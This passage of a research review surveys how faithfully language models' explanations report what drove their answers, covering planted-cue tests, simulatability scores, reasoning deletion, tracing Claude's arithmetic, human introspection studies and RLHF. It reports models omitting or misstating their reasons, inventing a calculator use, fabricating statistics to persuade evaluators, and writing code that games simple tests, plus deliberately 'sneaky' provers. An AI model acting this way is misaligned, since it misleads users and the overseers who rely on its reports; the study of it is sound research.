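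Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the cue. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor cue, the chance was close to 0.9 with 16 explanations. The chance rises with k for any model that occasionally mentions the cue, so the rise is not strong evidence for their view that single explanations often leave out the cue because they are compressed. If a model mentioned the cue 13% of the time on every question, the chance for 16 explanations would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. The differences between cues are more informative. When the cue was in the prompt's metadata, or consisted of black squares marking an answer, extra explanations hardly raised the chance for the small models.

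Cue tests are also limited to influences that a researcher thought to plant. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations gave gender as a reason.

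*Walk the Talk?* (2025) introduced a score for explanations when the model's true reasons are hidden. The researcher changes one concept in the question at a time, such as gender or age, and measures how much the model's answers shift. The score is the correlation between the size of each concept's effect and how often the explanations cite that concept as an influence. Poor explanations can also score high. If three concepts have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the explanations cite them 6%, 3% and 0% of the time, the correlation is 1, even though 94% of the explanations leave out the most influential concept.

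Finally, the strongest models have largely stopped following the usual cues. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, and report that Claude Opus 4 had already begun to ignore the cues reliably. Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a cue changes only ten answers, a single admission moves the score by ten percentage points. A model that ignores professors' opinions may still be influenced by other things it doesn't mention.

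### Predicting answers to changed questions

Counterfactual simulatability can score an explanation without a planted cue. A simulator (a person or another model) reads the explanation and predicts how the original model will answer a different question. A faithful explanation should reveal how the model decides, and so help the simulator predict its answers to similar questions.

The simulator has to predict the answer to a different question because of answer leakage. An explanation that ends "Thus, a monkey would not outlive a human being" gives away the answer to the original question, so anyone can predict that answer whether or not the explanation is faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested simulatability on models edited so that the real reason for an answer was known. For example, one copy of a model might be edited to give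 Berlin as the capital of France, and another to give London. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. "No, because London is the capital" is a false explanation of the first copy's answer, but it still lets a simulator predict "no". When the simulator had to predict the original answer, simulatability scored the true explanation above the false one only about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

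Chen and colleagues avoided this by having language models write new questions related to each explanation. They kept only those for which the explanation implied an answer, and calculated

precision = correct predictions ÷ questions for which the explanation implies an answer

In a check, a model had to explain the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score can at least detect very bad explanations.

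High precision can still be misleading, because the simulator may know the model's habits or simply know the right answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) warns that it is hard to make sure people use the explanation and not their own knowledge of the world. Mayne and colleagues deal with this by having each simulator make two predictions, one with the explanation and one with only the model's original answer. If A₁ is the accuracy with the explanation and A₀ the accuracy without it, their score is

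normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀)

If the simulator's accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the gain is 0.04/0.20 = 20%, so the explanation removed a fifth of the simulator's errors. A negative gain means that the explanation made the simulator less accurate. Mayne and colleagues took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from real datasets, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two details. Explanations from all 18 models they tested improved the simulators' accuracy, with gains from 11% to 37%.

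Hase and Potts use a similar baseline and also choose harder questions. When a language model writes their changed questions, they keep only those that the tested model and the simulator would answer differently. The simulator then can't succeed by giving its own answer, so it has to rely on the explanation. But the score then measures how well explanations work on surprising cases, which may be very different from ordinary ones.

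A high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from cholesterol, but its explanation cites age. If older patients in the test tend to have higher cholesterol, a simulator that relies on the explanation will often predict the model's answers correctly. A faithful explanation can also get a low score. Mayne and colleagues use an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The simulator then has to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation may be completely true, but it doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

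Explanations that help on average can still mislead in individual cases. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five of Mayne and colleagues' simulators to predict wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

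### Deleting or altering the reasoning

If a model writes its reasoning before the answer, researchers can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. They can replace all of it with three dots, cut it off early or insert a mistake. The simplest score for each of these tests is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Paraphrasing tests reverse the scoring, because rewording a faithful explanation shouldn't change the answer. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea by contradicting an explanation and checking whether the model's prediction shifts.

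These tests measure whether the text affects the answer, not whether it is true. If a cue leads the model to write a bad argument, that argument can pass because deleting it removes part of the cue's influence. A correct account can fail if the model didn't need to write it down. For instance, a model might calculate internally that the triangle's perimeter is 30 cm and then accurately write out the same calculation, so deleting the text would not change the answer. Mayne and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as models do more reasoning before they write anything.

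Another problem is that damaged text is unlike anything the model normally reads. If a chain of thought stops in the middle of a sentence, the answer may change because the input is strange. When Zaman and Srivastava altered their early-cutoff test to leave complete sentences, its results changed noticeably. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tries to avoid odd inputs by intervening on activations. It checks whether the activations that matter for the answer also matter for the explanation. (Descriptions of activations have a score of their own, based on whether one can reconstruct the activation from its description.)

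Deletion nevertheless did best in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment with edited models. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave the true explanation a higher score than the false one in 56% to 89% of pairs, depending on the task and model. Most other scoring methods were close to 50% on at least some tasks. Measuring how much the answer's probability changed, and not only whether the answer changed, also helped. On one fact-checking task, this raised the success rate of the deletion test from 50% to 83%.

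Such experiments are the closest thing researchers have to an answer key, but they are imperfect. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and made most edits by adding false information to the prompt. A check suggested that the edits for the analogy questions often hadn't worked.

### Whether the scores agree

If all these scores measured faithfulness well, they would mostly agree. Zaman and Srivastava took explanations that had failed a cue test because they did not mention the cue, and gave them two other tests. In the first, they replaced the reasoning with dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model. In the second, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For the same small model, at least half of the explanations they could test this way passed. But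 an explanation passes if forgetting any single step changes the answer, so longer explanations have more chances to pass.

Their judge, a language model used to detect whether an explanation admitted the cue's influence, was also weak. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time but found only 31% of the admissions, so its accuracy was high despite low recall, as in the worked example. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the comparison using only explanations that contained no words from the cue and reached the same conclusions.

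In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found that two faithfulness scores gave conflicting labels to about half of explanations. Some of this disagreement comes from how the labels were assigned, because one score labelled only its top quarter as faithful while the other had no such limit. If the other score labelled half as faithful and the two were unrelated, they would disagree half the time (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.5). *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) avoids such cutoffs by comparing rankings. Across five models and three sets of questions, scores based on correlation had average rank correlations of only 0.00 to 0.22 with a score based on intervention.

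Different scores can agree when the task is simple. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning learned to follow cues in arithmetic problems but rarely mentioned them. Scores based on the model's structure, its behaviour and the effects of interventions gave consistent results. Agreement is probably easier to get with one known cue than when many influences combine, as in a hiring decision.

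Luo and colleagues show that one instruction can move the scores in opposite directions. When they told Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, to ignore any opinion the user expressed, its admission rate fell from 0.225 to 0.019, but the correlation between what influenced its answers and what it credited rose from 0.274 to 0.475. Such an instruction can reduce the influence of opinions, but it may also make the model less likely to admit any influence that remains. A developer who looked only at the admission rate would conclude that the instruction had made the explanations much worse.

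They also tested a method that guarantees a perfect admission rate of 1 by removing any cue the model fails to mention. After the model explains its answer, another model deletes everything from the question that the explanation didn't credit, and the first model answers again. The correlation rose to 0.873, though deletion helps here too by reducing both the influence and the mentions of a concept to zero. Simulatability gain, which the method doesn't guarantee, rose from −0.083 to 0.211, with wide margins of error. The method can be useful, since it keeps gender out of a hiring decision if the model doesn't admit to considering it. But it changes the answer to fit the explanation and doesn't make the model better at reporting its reasons.

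## Whether models' ordinary explanations match what drove the answer

Most language models have not been specially trained to explain themselves. Their explanations often leave out what changed their answer and sometimes describe a method they didn't use, but on average the explanations still help people predict what a model will do. People also explain themselves imperfectly, so judging models fairly requires comparing them with people.

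### Planted cues

In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-authors gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model hard reasoning questions with cues that favoured a particular answer. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was (A). As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), such cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. The team read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

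In 2025, a team at Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by adding six kinds of cue to multiple-choice exam questions. When a cue changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. A model trained with reinforcement learning to exploit cues more often still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

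Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 exam questions. Each model answered every question without a cue and then with each of six cues. The cues included a Stanford professor's opinion and a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that the cue suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the cue. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were almost unrelated to model size.

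How often models are found to acknowledge a cue depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging it. In one method, Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning relied on the cue. A second method counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords as acknowledging the cue and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Cue | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
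| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they acknowledged relying on the professor's opinion only about half the time. A model might write that the professor favours A, say it will check for itself, and then argue for A without admitting that the professor's opinion decided its answer. Young did not check either method against human labels. The wording of the cue also seems to matter. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, compared with 39% in Anthropic's, and Young attributes part of the difference to more explicit cues.

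Users who see only the final answer learn even less about what influenced it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading cue. In 55.4% of them, keywords related to the cue appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Young suggests that models systematically suppress mention of the cue. A simpler explanation is that the models were prompted to select one answer, not to say what had influenced them.

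### Less obvious influences

The strongest models now mostly ignore cues as blatant as these. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler influence, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what it knows about the user. One scenario concerns a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also sees a summary of the user's politics, or raw material such as emails from which it could infer them. This text appears either in the user's message or in a tool result, as if the model had looked through the user's files.

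The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and had a judge decide whether each model's reasoning stated an intention to fit the answer to the user's preference. Among answers that matched the preference, all 15 models stated this intention less often when the text indicating the preference came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. All the models were also less open about preferences they had to infer. Each question had only two sides, so some answers would have matched the preference by coincidence, and a model that didn't mention the preference in those cases would have been describing its reasoning accurately. They reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position even without the cue.

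Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and say how it had shaped the answer, but this did not reliably make them more open. The difference between messages and tools shrank for seven models and grew for four. For four of the seven, it shrank mostly because the models more often followed preferences in the user's message without saying so.

An overseer who reads the reasoning may therefore miss such tailoring. Gema and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna score transcripts from eight of the models for signs of it. Its scores would rank an answer that followed the user's preference above one that did not 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer improved this by at most two percentage points.

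Other studies have examined more ordinary decisions for influences that a model's reasoning does not mention. For *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers added one sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications and left the financial details unchanged. This changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. *Value Leakage* (2026) covers how a model's own values can bias its answers. In one test, Claude models sometimes mentioned a conflict of interest in their reasoning without acknowledging that it had affected the answer. In another, the models mostly did not mention any possible bias.

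*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test of whether a model fails to mention blatantly illogical steps in its reasoning because it cannot recognise them. Researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own reasoning in a new conversation, and it flagged a step as illogical in all 13 questions where people had confirmed such an error. It also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions. Flagging questions at random at a rate of 40 in 56 would catch all 13 only about 1% of the time, so the model probably did recognise its errors, even though it had not mentioned them while reasoning.

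### Asking the model afterwards

A user can also ask a model why it gave an answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would then report a reason that had definitely affected them. They wrote the reason into the model's reasoning so that they would know what it was.

The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". The models' answers almost always included a particular item, in this case Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that it should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. In a more extreme version, the reason was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The expected item then appeared in only 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model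 and the reason.

When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models often gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover different fields. Qwen3-8B disclosed the milder reason in 14.2% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 35.3% and Qwen3-235B in 70.9%. Disclosure rates for the extreme reason were between 1.0% and 17.9%.

These rates may be too low, because the researchers seem to have asked the question even when the answer still included the item. If so, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the milder reason in about 63% of the cases where it had left the item out (35.3 ÷ 56.4). Post-training teaches models to avoid hateful remarks, which may be why the models rarely repeated the extreme reason. This omission would still be a problem for an overseer, who most needs to know about bad reasons.

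### How Claude adds 36 and 59

To show that a model has described the wrong method, researchers have to know which method it used. The clearest case is the sum mentioned earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) worked out what each relevant feature represented by recording its response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then traced how those features combined to produce 95.

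Claude gets its rough estimate of 92 by treating the sum as a number near 36 plus a number near 60. A separate path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which in turn activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They also traced the answer Claude gave in this conversation and found the same features active. The explanation is partly right, since Claude did combine the 6 and the 9. But the tracing showed no sign of carrying, and the explanation leaves out the rough estimate.

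Lindsey and colleagues also found the table feature active in text that isn't about arithmetic. For example, it helps Claude complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995, which can be found by adding the volume number to a year ending in 9. When they swapped the feature for the one that handles 9 + 9, the last digit of the year changed from 5 to 8, which is good evidence that the feature does the arithmetic.

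Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a likely reason for the mismatch. A model learns to explain sums by imitating human-written explanations, which describe carrying digits. But it has to learn to do the sums without such a guide, so it develops its own method. If this is right, a model will tend to misdescribe any skill it performs differently from people. Better next-token prediction would not fix this, because the human explanation would remain the most likely text. Claude may also be unable to report its addition method. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude can describe some of its internal representations when asked but not others, and it is unclear which group the addition features belong to.

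Reasoning written before the answer can be just as misleading. When Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude's computation on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found that Claude did take the square root of 64, as it had written. But a harder problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude cannot work out. Claude claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the tracing showed no sign of a calculation.

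In another version of the problem, the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, though it is actually about 0.755. A reader would think Claude had calculated the 0.8 first and then used it to get 4. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's steps changed to match it.

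These cases show what can happen but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying result from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model now.

### Games that models can play but not explain

Researchers can check a model's explanations without tracing its calculations by teaching it a task whose rules they already know. In February 2026, Emil Ryd and colleagues taught two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to do four tasks without writing any reasoning. They then asked the models to explain their answers and state the rules.

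The easiest task was to sort a short list of numbers into increasing order. In the second task, the model had to turn a pair of Greek letters into a colour, using one table that matched letters to numbers and another that matched numbers to colours. The instructions left out a necessary step, subtracting the smaller number from the larger. For example, if α is 12 and β is 5, the answer is the colour for 7. The tables changed every time, so the model could not memorise the answers.

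The third task was a new game on a four-by-four board. Each player has one piece, which moves one square at a time and can capture the other only from a "hot" square. Hot squares form a checkerboard pattern. The last task was to find the first move in chess puzzles.

The models got better at all four tasks, but their explanations of the board game and chess did not improve along with their play. These explanations often included made-up rules. In one model's explanation, a move was valid if the square between the two pieces was hot. Both models could explain sorting, though not reliably, and their explanations sometimes described putting the numbers in alphabetical order.

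Even a correct explanation was weak evidence here that the model was reporting what drove its answer, because anyone who sees a sorted list can guess the rule. This became clear in a version of the table task that used addition. After training, the model often stated the rule correctly, but it had guessed the rule about as often before any training.

Ryd and colleagues tested whether models explain a game better when they learn it by reasoning in writing. They used reinforcement learning to teach two models the board game, letting them write whatever reasoning they liked before each move. Both models learned to play, but neither learned to state the correct rules or give correct reasons for its moves. Throughout training, gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know the rules.

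The researchers mention several limits. The models learned the tasks so narrowly that they often did much worse on slightly different versions, and a broader grasp might be easier to put into words. Long training on chess damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess, so their bad explanations do not show that they lacked access to their reasons. The tasks were also much simpler than the behaviour people most want models to explain.

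In the online discussion, one reader doubted that results from two small models without reasoning training would apply to other models, but withdrew part of this objection when a researcher pointed out that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model. Another reader found the results unsurprising because nothing in the training rewarded a model for writing that it knew the rules. This reader suggested that a model can learn a rule either as something its assistant character knows or as a reflex like those it learns from next-token prediction, and that the character can't report a rule learned only as a reflex.

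The models may also have had no single rule to report. A model could play the hot-square game by following many local rules, as some of the Othello models seem to do. With best play, 86% of the game's positions are draws, so rough rules might be enough to choose acceptable moves. Ryd and colleagues compared the explanations with the official rules. A wrong explanation therefore shows that the model has not learned to describe the game, but not how it chose its moves.

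### Evidence that ordinary explanations help

The best evidence in favour of ordinary explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues, whose simulators made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they could read a model's explanation. The simulators' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

A model does not always give the same answer to the same question, so no explanation could have removed all the errors. The researchers estimated that a simulator that knew the most likely answer of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to every question would have removed 77.8% of the errors, compared with 35.6% for a simulator that read the model's explanations. Most of the errors that remained with the explanations therefore had causes other than this variation in the model's answers.

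The benefit also depended on the subject. Explanations removed an average of 42.8% of errors for questions about diabetes, but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. They helped least in the moral cases, where users may most want a model's reasons.

Hidden prejudice did not seem to be the main cause of misleading explanations. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled all the simulators more often if the changed case differed in education level or occupation, while changes in sex, race or age made no clear difference. This doesn't contradict the finding about religion in loan decisions, since a model's explanations can hide a particular bias even if most of the misleading ones have other causes.

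A more serious doubt is that the explanations may help without reporting the model's real reasons, since a good outside guess about why a model gave an answer might help just as much. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of errors, and those from other families removed 31.7%. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but explanations from other families provided most of the benefit.

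The simulators in this study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested people, asking them to predict a model's behaviour before and after seeing its explanations. According to Mayne and colleagues, Hong and Roth's results were also positive.

Reasoning written before an answer can also help readers predict that answer, although it gives less warning of bad behaviour. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash read the reasoning of another Google model, Gemma 27B, without any sentences that revealed the decision, and predicted whether Gemma would recommend honesty or deception. It was right about 97% of the time when Gemma recommended honesty, but only about 53% of the time when Gemma recommended deception.

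The researchers understate the second figure when they describe it as no better than chance. Gemini predicted deception in 53% of the deceptive cases and only about 3% of the honest ones, so a prediction of deception was usually right. But nearly half of the deceptive recommendations followed reasoning that looked honest.

### How well people explain themselves

Psychologists found similar faults in people long before anyone tested language models. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them when asked directly. As in Turpin's experiment,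 the explanations left out a cue that had influenced the choice.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, using widely shared ideas. In another experiment, people judged a job applicant from a file in which the researchers had varied facts such as her grades and whether she had spilled coffee. People's reports of what had influenced them bore little relation to what actually had, except when they were judging her intelligence. But the reports closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only been told about the situation. This resembles Claude's account of carrying the 1, and the finding that a model's own explanation is only slightly more useful than another model's.

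In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and co-authors asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed people pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap in no more than about a quarter of these trials. The rest of the time, they usually explained the choice without hesitation, and some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. Hao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a model, but changed its reasons rather than its choice.

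The comparison has limits. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are often right about their reasons, particularly when the real cause is obvious. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately while working on a problem than when they explain themselves later. If something similar is true of models, a chain of thought should be more trustworthy than an answer to "why did you say that?", though Claude's invented cosine shows that a chain of thought is not always trustworthy.

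These experiments make it hard to treat false explanations as proof that a model lacks human-like understanding. We don't conclude that people fail to understand addition just because they can't describe how their brains do it. A convincing explanation doesn't prove understanding either, because the model might only have learned which reasons people usually give.

A human standard is still too low for many uses of models' explanations. A manager's unconscious bias affects the applicants that manager sees, but if thousands of companies use the same model, one unmentioned bias affects all their applicants. Models are also easier to check. A researcher can give a model the same application thousands of times, changing only the applicant's religion, and compare the results with the model's explanations. This wouldn't work with a manager, who would remember the earlier versions.

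## Training on explanations that people write, approve or can check

The simplest way to train a model to explain itself is to show it explanations that people have written. Researchers tried this several years before ChatGPT. Later methods reward explanations that people approve of, or that a weaker model can check. These methods can make explanations more convincing or easier to check, but few compare an explanation with the process that produced the answer.

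### Explanations written by online workers

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The first sentence of each pair describes a scene, and a model has to decide whether the second follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence says that an adult holds a stick, and the second says that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The correct label is "contradiction", which an online worker explained by writing "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

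Models could often guess the label without comparing the sentences, partly because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. Explanations seemed promising because they were much harder to guess this way. A model that saw only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations.

The researchers tried two designs. In the first, a network chose a label and then wrote an explanation. Its labels were right 84% of the time, the same as without explanations, but only 35% of its explanations for correctly labelled pairs were correct. In the second design, one network wrote an explanation, and a separate network chose the label after seeing only that explanation. The best version got 64% of explanations and 82% of labels right. Hase and Potts note that a chain of thought also puts the explanation before the answer.

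In the second design, the explanation affects the label because the network that chooses the label receives only the explanation. But the effect may come from the explanation's wording rather than its meaning. Workers often wrote "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions and "X implies Y" when the second sentence followed from the first, so a network can often predict the label from the phrasing. This may be why the labels were right more often than the explanations. The design also doesn't show why the first network wrote the explanation it did.

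Two years later, in *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) further trained a single language model with 11 billion parameters to produce both labels and explanations. They added the word "explain" to the input whenever they wanted an explanation. For a film review that called the acting terrible, the model learned to write "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Raters judged whether each explanation supported its label. On a sample of 100 sentence pairs, they accepted 90% of the model's explanations, compared with 78% of those written by people.

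On a set of common-sense questions, the model's explanations were about as good after training on 100 human explanations as after training on all of them. A hundred examples can't teach a model much about the world, so the model had probably already learned what explanations sound like and only needed to learn when to give one and in what format. Narang and colleagues acknowledged that the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

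### Why imitation does not teach a model to report its reasons

When a model learns from human explanations, the loss is the usual one for next-token prediction:

loss = −log₂ p(human explanation | question, label)

The human explanation is the same however the model reaches its label. One of Narang and colleagues' test items pairs a person about to roll a bowling ball with a person napping on a couch. Suppose one model labels this a contradiction because it compared the two scenes, and another only because "napping" is common in contradictions. Training teaches both to write that nobody can nap and bowl at the same time. If the second model wrote "I chose this label because of the word 'napping'", the explanation would be faithful, but the model's loss would be higher.

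A model that reports its own reasons and one that reports a person's reasons can get the same score, which is the problem Christiano and colleagues described with their two reporters. The human explanations weren't reports of a decision either, because the workers saw the correct label before writing and were justifying an answer they had been given.

Imitation also doesn't make a model's explanations consistent with one another. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for contradictory explanations from the earlier model that explained before it answered. They trained a second model to work backwards from an explanation to a sentence that might have produced it. They then reversed the meaning of one of the earlier model's explanations, for instance by deleting "not", and had the second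 model write a sentence to match. If the earlier model gave exactly the reversed explanation for the new sentence, they had found a contradiction.

In one example, the first sentence described a man snowboarding. When the second sentence stated that he was outside in the snow, the model answered that this followed from the first, because "Snowboarding is done outside". When the second sentence stated only that he was outside, the model answered that this contradicted the first, because "Snowboarding is not done outside".

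Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the researchers found an estimated 443 different contradictions involving realistic sentences, a success rate of about 4.5%. The true rate could be higher, since they counted only exact matches. They found none when they searched by hand, so a developer who reads through some examples could easily miss the problem.

Camburu and colleagues point out that two contradictory explanations can both be faithful. For example, a model might detect a dog in a picture when asked one question and miss it when asked another. In the snowboarding case, the false statement led to the wrong label, because the label depended only on the explanation. The contradiction shows that the model was inconsistent about where people snowboard, which a reader would not have guessed from either explanation alone.

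### Training on human approval

Developers now also train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes models more accurate or only more convincing. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained the first model in two ways, using an automatic score that imitated either people's judgements of such arguments or people's general preferences between chatbot replies. People then judged answers from before and after training without being told which were which.

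| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

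The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. In one case, a model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Their programs became harder to read and better at passing the simple tests that evaluators wrote. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear structure made its mistake easy to find.

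Some of the effect probably comes from the conditions of the experiment. Evaluators had three minutes for a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, which is too long to read carefully in that time, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest official tests, not directly for human judgements. The researchers chose those tests because evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests themselves. Both models are now old and had only seven billion parameters.

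In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead of approval. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often. The problem was therefore the reward for approval, not reinforcement learning itself. Such a reward favours whatever persuades the evaluator, and a false explanation may persuade an evaluator who can't check it just as well as a true one.

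### Training for explanations that a weaker model can check

Rewarding only correct answers can cause a different problem by making a model's solutions hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school maths problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from less heavily trained versions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

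Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to train the model, called the prover, against a much smaller model, called the verifier, which was typically trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. They trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. They then trained the prover with reinforcement learning, instructing it each time to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the next round, they trained a new verifier on examples that included the sneaky solutions, so that the same kinds of errors no longer fooled it, and then trained the prover again.

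In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the correct answer is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set up the problem correctly but wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was right, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which led to an answer of 75. This error is harder to catch because the reader has to go back to the question.

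The aim is for the verifier to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject any incorrect solution a sneaky prover can produce. Kirchner and colleagues proved that in an idealised version of the game, the players reach a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold and the helpful prover is always correct. Real models give no such guarantee, and the reward they used in practice differs from the one in the theorem. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for its batch. Then

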